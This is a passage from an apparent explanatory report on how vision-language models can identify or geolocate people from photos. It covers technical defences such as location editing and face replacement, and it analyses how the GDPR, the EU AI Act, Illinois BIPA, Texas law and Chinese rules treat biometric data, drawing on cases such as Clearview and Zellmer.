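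The table compares it with simpler defences against GPT-5-mini. The last column measures how closely the pixels match the original, with higher values closer.

| Defence | Placed within 1 km | Similarity (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | – |
| Removing the clues | 10.9% | 30.2 |
| Adding a false-location watermark | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Having an image generator move the scene | 9.5% | 15.8 |
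| GeoShift | 2.5% | 33.8 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the share fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, and the median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. Compressing the photos made almost no difference. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini three guesses and counted any correct one, it placed 5.1% of photos within 1 km and 27.1% within 25 km, so the right town was often still among its guesses.

In 65% of the failures, the model detected a conflict between the edited clues and the rest of the photo. Several photos of one place create more chances to detect a conflict, especially if the system edits each photo to suggest a different city. Shi and colleagues suggest giving all of them the same false location.

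Both versions sent the photo to a Google model for editing, so the user had to trust a company with the picture they wanted to protect. The edited photo also contains false information, which may be fine for a holiday snapshot but would be unacceptable in journalism or as evidence.

### Replacing faces in retrieved images

Some assistants search a collection of images and pass the best matches to a chat model, which uses them to answer. An operator can anonymise the images before they reach the model. In *Identity-Decoupled Anonymization for Visual Evidence in Multi-modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) separate each face into one code for identity and another for features such as pose, expression and gaze. They replace the identity code with one drawn from a gallery of other people and generate a new face. The fast version of their method takes about 42 milliseconds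 per image.

In a test with celebrity photos, face-recognition systems re-identified 2.8% of faces that had been replaced with new ones, compared with 42.1% after ordinary blurring. Replacement also preserved far more useful information than blurring. The chat model correctly answered 85.4% of questions about other visual details when faces were replaced, compared with 49.3% when they were blurred and 88.2% with the original photos. An adversary who trained a recognition system on pairs of original and anonymised photos raised the re-identification rate for replaced faces only to 7.9%.

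These figures apply only if the adversary never sees the original photo, and they cover only the face. Text and surroundings could still identify Whitmore. The system also searches the unaltered collection before it replaces any faces. If someone searches for "Clara Whitmore" and the system returns a woman with a new face, the search has still revealed who she is, so the operator would also need to restrict searches by name.

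A smaller risk is that the substitute face might resemble someone in the gallery of real people that supplies its identity code, closely enough to cause a false match. Drawing the code from a larger gallery, or from a blend of several people, might reduce this risk.

### What happens to copies already in circulation?

A photo's protection is fixed when its owner posts it, while the models used to analyze it improve. The owner can replace the photo on their own page but not the copies that others have saved. Newer recognition systems can therefore defeat the protection, as DiffAM's poor results against them show.

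Shi and colleagues argue that their kind of edit should stay effective longer than a faint pixel pattern, which depends on how a particular model processes images, because any model can read a sign that says "Sydney". This is a good reason to prefer changing the evidence when the person doesn't mind a false photo. But a stronger model would also be better at spotting the contradictions that already caused most of GeoShift's failures. Fully covering a badge or cropping out the bag is cruder but leaves less for a future model to recover.

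A company that runs a model on its own servers can edit it for every user at once. If the company has published the weights, people can keep using the old version, and they can retrain the new one to bring back what the company had hidden.

Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that their edit is quick and doesn't require retraining the rest of a product, so willing operators can apply it to systems already in use. They reject the simpler idea of filtering names because anyone distributing the model would have to include the list of people who wanted to be forgotten. But their own method could leak some of the same information. A name whose embedding almost exactly matches that of "human" would stand out from ordinary unfamiliar names and suggest that its owner had asked for removal.

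Deleting a name from one model doesn't keep it out of the next, either. A developer who trains a new model on the same web pages would teach it Whitmore's name again, unless they removed her from the data first.

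## Which European rules on biometric data apply?

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any organised use of photos of identifiable people, and its rules are stricter when the purpose is to identify someone by their face. The AI Act bans a few biometric practices and will treat some others as high-risk from December 2027. A company that offers a general chat model has duties under the GDPR, but the AI Act's biometric rules mostly don't apply unless someone combines the model with a face database.

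The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with the same definition of biometric data, but no equivalent of the AI Act.

### When does a photo become biometric data?

Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, biometric data is personal data that meets three conditions:

- It results from specific technical processing.
- It relates to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.
- It allows or confirms that person's unique identification.

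Although the article gives facial images as an example of biometric data, a photograph qualifies only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. This condition comes from Recital 51, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing several "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. One is biometric data processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Data can therefore meet the definition of biometric data because it makes identification possible, but this part of the prohibition applies only if someone is using it for that purpose.

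The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, considers that publishing a photo doesn't also publish the biometric template someone could make from it. Clara Whitmore's portrait on the school website therefore doesn't give anyone permission to turn her face into a template.

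An ordinary photo can also fall under Article 9 if it reveals, for example, someone's religion or sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the article covers data that reveals such facts indirectly. Hong and colleagues found a high-school student in a training set, named in a news photo from a queer event. The student might have a stronger claim based on what the photo reveals than on biometrics.

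### Four cases

The table applies the definition to four stages at which a company might process Whitmore's data. Each row is an interpretation of the text, and the last three are open to dispute.

| What the company processes | Personal data? | Biometric data? | Does Article 9's biometric rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training photo with her name in the caption | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
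| A CLIP embedding of the photo | Yes, if someone can link it to her | Disputed | Probably only if the purpose is to identify her |
| A link between her face and name in a model's weights | Yes, if someone could realistically get it out | Disputed | Disputed |
| A stranger's request to name her from her face | Yes | Probably | Probably |

Training runs the photo through an image encoder, which is technical processing in the everyday sense, but the developer's aim is to match images with text. Under the EDPB's guidelines on video cameras, footage falls under Article 9 only if someone has specifically processed it to help identify a person. A developer who trains on captions with names can still foresee that the model will learn some faces. That is a good reason to expect safeguards, but it does not make learning faces the purpose of the training.

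A CLIP embedding is harder to classify. It results from technical processing, and for many celebrities it contains enough information to pick the right name from a list. The definition doesn't require that anyone designed the system to recognise people. But the embedding also represents clothes and background, and it probably wouldn't identify most people. Under Article 9, the use should matter more than the format. A company is trying to identify Whitmore if it searches its embeddings for every photo of her, but not if it searches them for "beach".

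When an association is stored in a model's weights, the first dispute is whether those weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data, because they hold only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. Others argue that the form of storage shouldn't matter if a simple query returns the information.

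Even if the association is personal data, it may not be biometric data. The weights contain no separate template of Whitmore's face, and identification happens only when someone supplies a new photo. But the model learned the association by processing her face, and the association lets others identify her. If Article 9's rules on biometric data applied, a developer would need explicit consent or another exception for everyone the model had learned to identify, which is hardly possible with data from the public web.

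The request to name a stranger is the clearest case, because its only purpose is identification. Article 4(14) doesn't require a comparison of templates, so it can apply to a chat model that doesn't make one. If the model instead reads Whitmore's name from her badge, the biometric rule doesn't apply, but the rest of the GDPR does.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong incentive to argue that their models are anonymous. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and set two conditions:

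1. The likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant.
2. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person whose data the developer used. Regulators should consider all means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should also examine how the developer selected and filtered the data, and whether it tested the model against known attacks. Without adequate documentation, a developer may be unable to show it met its obligations.

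Under this test, the CLIP models that Webster and Furon attacked are probably not anonymous, since the attack recovered about a third of the names from the most exposed model. It requires several photos and a long list of names, both of which are easy to get for public figures. The victims were mostly famous, but the GDPR protects famous people too. The result doesn't show that the same models hold retrievable data about people who aren't famous, but the test depends on the most exposed people, not the average person.

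Passing the test is much harder to demonstrate than failing it. If a tester tried to extract the names of 300 people and failed every time, the true success rate could still be almost 1%, or up to 100,000 people in a dataset that names ten million. The tester would also have to try both photos and names, because a model can fail with one and succeed with the other, as Liu and colleagues' unlearning experiments showed.

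The anonymity test in Opinion 28/2024 concerns only people whose data was used to train the model. A model could pass that test and still identify Whitmore from the bag on her chair in a photo. The GDPR would then not apply to the model's weights, but it would apply to the company that processed the photo and produced the answer.

If a model was trained unlawfully and still contains personal data, the EDPB says regulators should decide case by case whether later use is also unlawful. A company that deploys another developer's model should check how that developer built it. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the earlier breach shouldn't affect its later operation. Regulators can impose fines or, in serious cases, order a company to delete the model.

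The opinion isn't binding law, though national regulators normally follow the EDPB's positions. It expressly leaves out the rules on special categories, so it doesn't settle whether a stored association is biometric data.

### Access and erasure

Under Article 15, Whitmore can ask a company whether it processes her data and, if so, request a copy. The company normally has a month to respond. It can search its training captions for her name fairly easily, but to find photos without her name, it might have to run face recognition over the entire dataset. Whitmore could consent to a search for her own face, but the search would also create templates of everyone else, who haven't consented.

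Article 11 partly resolves this by not requiring a company to collect extra information just to work out whose data it holds. The company must still consider information that the person provides, such as the address of a web page with her photo. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that a company only needs to make a reasonable and proportionate search.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, for example if the processing was unlawful or they have successfully objected to it. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some research. Deleting a photo from a dataset is simple, but the GDPR doesn't specify what a developer must do about a model already trained on it.

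Under a strict reading, the developer would have to remove the association, because the model still contains the data as long as a query can return it. An output filter would be enough under a more lenient reading, because retraining is expensive. France's regulator, CNIL, accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate. But a filter for Whitmore's name would not stop people from querying downloaded copies of the weights.

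The former police officer whom Grok falsely named had a different problem, because the information was wrong. The GDPR and its UK version require personal data to be accurate and give people the right to have errors corrected. That right is easier to apply to a database entry than to a model that may produce a different name each time someone asks.

### Does the GDPR apply to the person asking?

The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals acting in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". This exemption clearly covers someone who asks a chat model about an old family photo. Someone who photographs Whitmore in a café and asks for her name is a harder case, because the motive may be private curiosity but she is a stranger in a public place. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a home security camera that also filmed a public street fell outside the exemption. A single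 photo is less intrusive than continuous recording, so *Ryneš* doesn't settle the café case.

If the person then posts Whitmore's name publicly online, the exemption no longer applies, as the court had already held in *Lindqvist* (2003). The exemption never covers the company that runs the model, because Recital 18 states that the GDPR applies to those who provide the means for personal processing.

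The AI Act has a similar gap. Its duties for users don't apply to individuals in their personal, non-professional activities, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text. A stalker might therefore fall outside both laws, and the victim would have to rely on national laws against harassment.

### Has the Digital Omnibus changed the GDPR?

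The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. They are not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now reach an agreement with the European Parliament.

One dispute concerns the definition of personal data. A Council working document from March, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), contains draft wording that wouldn't treat information as personal data for an organisation with no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. A photo of Whitmore could then be personal data for her school but not for a company that had no way to identify her. However, cheap tools for locating and searching photos would give more companies a way to identify her. White reports in *EU member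 states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states decided to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymised data.

According to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the Commission's proposed package would confirm that AI developers can rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis for training. It would also create an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data, including biometric data, that ends up in training sets. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the data from appearing in the model's answers.

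According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, European data protection regulators consider the first change unnecessary because the EDPB's opinion already accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis. The Austrian privacy group noyb is more critical, writing in *AI* (2026) that the member states' position creates "massive loopholes for AI". It also calls the change "passed", although the governments have so far agreed only on their negotiating position.

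### What does the AI Act ban?

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR. It leaves out the GDPR's condition about unique identification, so a measurement of someone's face can count even if it couldn't identify them. Three of the Act's bans are relevant here, all in force since February 2025. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

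The first ban covers AI systems that create or expand facial-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines say that a "database" can be any collection organised for rapid searching by computer, even a temporary or decentralised one. It doesn't have to exist solely for face recognition, as long as someone could use it for that.

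On that reading, a web-scale training set might qualify. LAION-400M, for example, came with CLIP embeddings and an index for finding similar images. But its creators collected images of all kinds, not faces in particular. The ban also covers only scraping by AI systems, and an ordinary web crawler may not be one. The guidelines exclude the collection of faces to train models that generate fictitious people. A model that can name real people isn't clearly covered by that exclusion, but a general training set still seems to be outside the ban. The ban would almost certainly apply to a developer that used AI to crop faces from web pages and indexed them for an assistant's search tool.

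The guidelines aren't binding, as Germany's Federal Network Agency notes in *Prohibited practices*, so courts could take a different view.

The second ban concerns biometric categorisation systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Safe-LLaVA tries to hide race, age, sex, weight and eye colour, but the ban covers only race among these. The ban also wouldn't cover inferring someone's religion from a necklace, because a necklace isn't biometric data.

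A general chat model isn't sold for this purpose, so its developer probably isn't breaking the ban. But the ban also covers use, which under the guidelines includes misuse (Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*). An employer that asked a chat model to guess applicants' ethnicity from their faces could therefore be breaking the ban.

The third ban stops police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent serious imminent threats, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police need prior approval from a court or independent authority, except in emergencies. The ban doesn't apply to private companies or individuals, so it wouldn't have stopped the Harvard students' demonstration with camera glasses.

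### Is a chat model high-risk?

The Act lists three kinds of biometric system as high-risk: remote identification, emotion recognition, and categorisation by sensitive or protected traits. Providers must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. For remote identification, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The definition of biometric identification requires a comparison with "biometric data of individuals stored in a database". The four routes to a name meet this requirement to different degrees.

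| Route | Is it biometric identification under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| An association learned in training | Unclear, because the weights may not be a database |
| Clues read from the image | No, if the model uses only signs, badges or buildings |
| Comparison with the user's photos | With one portrait, it is closer to verification, but a folder of named portraits might count |
| A search with outside tools | Yes, if a tool compares the face with an index, but no if it only searches for text |

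For the first route, a developer could argue that the weights contain no entries to compare a face with. A regulator could respond that the user gets the same result as they would from a database, and that the law shouldn't depend on how a company stores the information. The developer's argument fits the law's wording better.

Whether a system is high-risk also depends on its intended purpose. A general assistant whose developer forbids identification probably isn't high-risk, even if it sometimes names people. If a security company adapts the assistant to identify visitors, the company takes on the provider's duties. Face-recognition glasses such as the ones Meta considered would much more clearly be high-risk, because the software compares strangers' faces with stored templates. Meta wouldn't share the exemption that wearers would normally have as private users.

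None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a separate law from the GDPR proposal, moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

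The amendment left the three biometric bans unchanged. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It lets more developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would work and they follow strict safeguards. This could help them check whether a chat model matches faces less accurately for some ethnic groups.

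### The Clearview cases

Clearview AI is the main European test case for how data protection law applies to faces scraped from the web. Its search engine relies on templates made from billions of photos. Five European regulators have fined the company.

| Regulator | Announced | Fine | Further action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Ordered deletion and banned further collection |
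| UK | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Ordered deletion; Clearview appealed |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Ordered deletion and banned further collection |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Added €5.2 million in 2023 for non-compliance |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Threatened up to €5.1 million more for non-compliance |

As FPF describes, the regulators found that Clearview had no legal basis for its processing, violated Article 9, and failed to respect people's rights of access and erasure. Austria's regulator also found the processing unlawful in 2023 but didn't impose a fine.

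The fines are hard to collect because Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. It didn't formally object to the Dutch decision, so it lost its right to appeal. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria.

In the UK, a tribunal cancelled Clearview's fine in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, which the tribunal considered outside the law's scope. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*).

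UK law covers a foreign company without British customers if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview argues that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International responds that serving foreign police doesn't exempt a company from the UK GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The appeal concerns whether UK law applies, so a defeat for Clearview wouldn't settle whether the fine was justified.

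These decisions apply only partly to vision-language models. Clearview made templates to identify people, so Article 9 clearly applied. A developer that trains a model on captioned photos can say it had another purpose, and its model holds no gallery of faces to search. But the regulators' other findings don't depend on a gallery. The developer still needs a legal basis for collecting Whitmore's photo and has to respond if she asks what it holds about her. It would also struggle to use Clearview's argument about jurisdiction if it offered its assistant to people in Europe, because the GDPR expressly covers foreign companies that do so.

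## Which rules apply in the United States and elsewhere?

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. Several states restrict what companies can do with people's faces, and Illinois also lets the people affected sue. Courts haven't settled whether an image embedding counts as a face scan under these laws, or when a company is responsible for one that its software creates.

### The Illinois law

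Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) protects "biometric identifiers", which include fingerprints, voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry", a phrase the Act doesn't define. Photographs are not biometric identifiers, so a company doesn't need consent under BIPA to store a picture of Clara Whitmore, but it may need consent to scan her face in that picture.

Before collecting a scan, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data. It must also get their written consent, which can be an electronic signature, but it can't sell the data even with consent. The company must publish a deletion policy and delete the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

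People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or for their actual losses if those are higher. They can also claim legal fees. They don't have to show that the violation harmed them.

In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan was a separate violation. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 working days could then claim for 500 violations, or $500,000 at the lower rate. In 2024, the state legislature changed the law so that repeatedly collecting the same identifier from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, and the employee could claim $1,000. Disclosures count once per recipient, so if the employer also passed the data to three companies without consent, the total could reach $4,000.

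In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that the new rule also applies to cases pending when it took effect, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* notes that the Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, so the state court could still disagree.

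Even with one payment per person, damages could reach billions of dollars. In June 2026, a federal judge let iPhone users bring a class action against Apple over face grouping in its Photos app. The local outlet Cities 92.9 reports that the case could include 6.5 million people, which would put potential damages between $6.5 billion and $32.5 billion.

### Is an embedding a scan of face geometry?

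BIPA excludes photographs, but that exclusion may not cover embeddings computed from them. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Chicago rejected the argument that it covers face templates made from photos. If the exclusion covered everything calculated from a photo, BIPA would hardly apply to face recognition at all. The judge in the Apple case, however, ruled for the company on its "face crops", presumably because a cropped photograph is still a photograph.

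The word "geometry" in BIPA is harder to interpret. Older face-recognition systems measured distances between features such as the eyes and nose. Modern networks learn their own features, and none of the numbers they produce has to correspond to a particular distance. If BIPA covered only explicit measurements, it would exclude most current face recognition. But an image search for "beach" could involve face scans of everyone in the photos if the law covered any numbers calculated from a picture of a face.

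The most important ruling on what counts as an identifier is the Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's tagging feature converted each detected face into a string of numbers called a "face signature". It compared this with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition, then immediately deleted the signature.

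The appeals court held that BIPA protects more than a company's customers. It found that the Act's wording requires Facebook to get consent even from strangers, which a lower court had thought unreasonable. Zellmer still lost, because the appeals court decided that a face scan is a biometric identifier only if it can identify someone.

Meta's evidence was a product manager's statement that nobody could reconstruct a face from a signature or use a signature to identify someone who wasn't a Facebook user. Zellmer responded that signatures could predict age and gender. The court noted that the system had once matched Zellmer to a woman, and found that age and gender wouldn't identify anyone.

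A company can, however, identify someone without reconstructing their face. Face signatures helped Facebook identify its users because it had templates to compare them with, but it had no template of Zellmer. On this reading, the same kind of data can be an identifier for one person and not for another, depending on what else the company has. Facebook had earlier agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims from Illinois users over the same feature.

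A film star suing over CLIP embeddings could offer evidence that Zellmer lacked. Webster and Furon's attack matched photos directly with names and needed no stored face templates. Whitmore's case would be much weaker if the model had never learned her name, unless the company also held a labelled portrait of her to compare with the new photo.

The Apple case may provide a more direct answer. In June, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel described the Photos app's "faceprints" as lists of numbers that distinguish faces but don't come with names. But Apple knows the names of its device users, so it might be able to match faceprints to names. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 September the judge left for trial whether the faceprints, each 128 numbers long, are scans of face geometry and whether they can identify anyone. A ruling against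 Apple wouldn't automatically cover CLIP, because Apple makes its faceprints to tell people apart, whereas a CLIP embedding describes the whole picture.

### Who controls the data?

BIPA applies only to a company that possesses or obtains biometric data. In August 2026, in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, the Seventh Circuit considered how this limit applies to software that runs on a customer's own phone. According to the opinion, published on FindLaw, Samsung's Gallery app creates face templates to group pictures of the same person, and users sued because Samsung hadn't asked for written consent.

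The court dismissed the case because the users hadn't plausibly alleged that Samsung controlled the templates. It compared the company to the maker of a camera lucida, an optical device that helps artists trace what they see. The artist, rather than the device's maker, creates and keeps the portraits. The court assumed, without deciding, that the templates were biometric data.

Apple had less success seven weeks later. Its software can sync faceprints to Apple's servers, and Rosenstengel held that end-to-end encryption didn't remove the company's control over them. As Rijo explains, it was enough that Apple could lock, move or delete the data, even though it couldn't read it. Rosenstengel did not decide whether Apple also controls faceprints that never leave a user's device.

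This distinction matters for vision-language models. A company that runs a chat model on its own servers controls the embeddings while it processes a photo. If someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, the developer's position is more like Samsung's. Face-recognition glasses such as Meta's unreleased NameTag could fall between the two if the faceprints stayed on the phone but the company could update them remotely.

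### Lawsuits over AI models

Several lawsuits now test BIPA against AI products, but none has produced a ruling on whether a vision-language model's embeddings are face scans.

An Illinois resident sued over Grok in October 2026, alleging that the chatbot collects and keeps faceprints without written consent (MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026)). Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* reports that the proposed class action concerns users who upload photos of their faces to create edited images. The company deals with these users directly, so it could ask for their consent much more easily than for a passer-by's.

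*Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) describes allegations that Meta extracted biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photos for a face-recognition system. Meta has asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss a proposed class action over training AI models on users' faces, arguing that the plaintiffs can't show that it used their particular photos (Law360, *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*).

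Amazon and its doorbell-camera company Ring make a similar argument about their Familiar Faces feature. They say the plaintiffs haven't shown that it processed their faces, and that broader state laws can't create biometric claims that lawmakers didn't authorise (Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

Identity inference could help some plaintiffs respond to this argument. But a positive result wouldn't show that the company used a particular Facebook photo, so the company's own training records would be better evidence.

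Meta also argues that BIPA doesn't apply to it because it has a financial services subsidiary. The Act exempts financial institutions and their affiliates that are subject to a federal financial privacy law. The Seventh Circuit applied an exemption to a company that supplied voice identification to a financial firm, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). Meta's argument goes much further, since photos on Instagram are unrelated to its financial services. If the argument succeeded, any large technology company with a payments business might avoid BIPA.

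### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* prohibits capturing a record of a person's face geometry for a commercial purpose without informing them and getting their consent. Consent doesn't have to be in writing. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals can't sue (Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*).

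The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* changed the state's biometric law in January 2026. It clarifies that a photo's presence on the internet doesn't amount to consent unless the person pictured made it public. The law firm Alston & Bird reads this to mean that a business still needs consent if someone else posted the image. A face-search company couldn't treat the school's staff page as Whitmore's consent, but her own public Instagram account might count.

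A second change exempts developing, training and offering AI systems, unless a system is used or deployed to identify a particular person. A developer that trains a general chat model on captioned photos therefore seems to be exempt, but a company that offers an app for naming strangers does not. If a company collects face data for training and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, it is subject to the law's deletion rules and penalties for that data.

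The wording doesn't make clear whose purpose counts. A customer who uses a general assistant to identify a passer-by is using the system to identify a specific individual, even if the developer forbids it. But it would be odd for one user's misuse to cancel the exemption for the whole model, so a court would probably look at the company's purpose in deploying it.

The 2026 Act also restricts how Texas government bodies use AI to identify people, but its definition of biometric data for this rule excludes anything generated from a photograph. A faceprint made from a holiday photo might therefore be covered when a company makes it but not when a state agency does. The rule separately restricts agencies from gathering images from the internet to identify someone without consent, but only if doing so would violate the person's legal rights.

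Texas has obtained larger biometric settlements than any other state. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over its use of facial data, the first settlement under the state's biometric privacy law (Texas Lawbook's *Texas Emerges as a Leading Force in State Privacy Law Enforcement*). Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025, but that also covered location tracking and private browsing, so it isn't clear how much was for biometrics. Because both cases settled, neither produced a ruling on what counts as a record of face geometry.

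### Other states and the federal government

State laws differ most in who can enforce them and in how they treat data made from photographs.

| State | Who can enforce the main biometric rules? | Data made from a photo |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anyone whose rights are violated | Courts have allowed claims over face templates |
| Texas | The attorney general | No general exclusion for companies |
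| Washington | The attorney general under the 2017 biometric law | Excluded from the 2017 law |
| Colorado | The attorney general and district attorneys | Includes facial templates that can identify someone |
| California | The attorney general and the state privacy agency | Includes images from which someone could extract a faceprint, if meant for identification |

Washington's 2017 law has little effect on models that work from photos because of its exclusion. However, the state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 includes biometric data in its definition of health data and lets individuals sue. Since July 2025, Colorado has required companies to get consent to collect biometric identifiers, even if they are too small to be covered by the rest of its privacy law.

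California gives people rights to see, delete and limit the use of their data, but they can generally sue only over data breaches. Since January 2025, its privacy law has made explicit that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. This largely avoids the European argument about whether a model's weights contain personal data, but it doesn't specify how a company must delete one person's information from a model.

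The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In a 2023 policy statement, it warned that collecting biometric information secretly, or failing to assess foreseeable harm, may be unfair.

In 2021, the photo app Everalbum settled FTC allegations that it had misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts. The FTC made it delete the photos, along with the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. The FTC alleged that the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches, leading staff to follow or accuse innocent customers. A company that sells an assistant for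 naming strangers could face a similar complaint if it ignored evidence that many of the names were wrong.

Clearview AI settled two major cases in Illinois involving the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). In 2022, it agreed with the American Civil Liberties Union to stop offering its face database to most private companies and individuals nationwide. In 2025, a federal judge approved a class-action settlement that gave people in the database a 23% stake, then worth about $52 million, because the company couldn't afford a large cash payment. Neither settlement required Clearview to shut down its search engine.

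### A passer-by in Chicago

Suppose Whitmore is visiting Chicago. A stranger photographs her in the street, uploads the picture to an assistant and asks for her name. The table gives the likely strength of a BIPA claim against each party. These ratings are an interpretation, since no court has decided such a case.

| How the assistant finds her name | The user | The model's developer | The app maker |
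|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned her face in training | Weak | Open | Weak, if it only passes on the photo |
| The model reads her badge | Very weak | Weak | Very weak |
| The model compares her with a portrait the user supplies | Weak | Open, but stronger | Weak, if it only passes on the photo |
| The app compares her face with its own index of templates | Weak | Very weak, if the model only reads the results | Strong |

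BIPA covers individuals as well as companies and, unlike the GDPR, has no exception for private use, so a user could in principle be liable for scanning a stranger's face. But the user in this example uploads a photograph and receives a name, neither of which is a biometric identifier. The risk would be greater if they ran face-recognition software on their own phone and stored the templates, because under the Samsung ruling the person using such a tool is the one who collects the data.

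The developer converts the photo into an embedding on its own servers, without Whitmore's written consent. If the model names her from her face alone, the developer would struggle to argue that the data can't identify her. The model's refusal to name her might not be a complete defence, because under *Zellmer* it matters what the data could be used for, not only what the company did with it. The developer could still argue that the embedding isn't a scan of face geometry. It could also argue that it deleted the data too quickly to have collected it, a question *Zellmer* left open.

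The model creates an embedding of the whole photo even if it reads the name from a badge. The badge weakens a claim because reading a name from it does not show whether the numbers representing Whitmore's face could identify her.

An app maker that keeps its own face index faces the most legal risk, since it has stored templates and uses them to identify people. If it sends the photo to an outside face search engine instead, the claim is mainly against the search company. Whitmore could receive $1,000 or $5,000 for one violation, which would rarely justify a lawsuit by itself. These cases are worth bringing mostly because lawyers can combine thousands of claims.

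If the same thing happened in Dallas, the user would probably not be liable, because the Texas law covers only commercial purposes. The developer could rely on the training exemption, but the app maker probably couldn't. Whitmore would have to ask the attorney general to act.

### China, Canada and Australia

China's rules on face recognition, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, took effect on 1 June 2025. An organisation must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need to use the technology. If it relies on consent, the consent must be separate and informed. Organisations that store facial data on 100,000 people must register with the authorities. As in Texas, the rules exempt research and algorithm training, though China's general privacy law still applies. A developer could therefore train a model without following the face recognition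 rules, but might have to follow them when a product uses the model to identify people.

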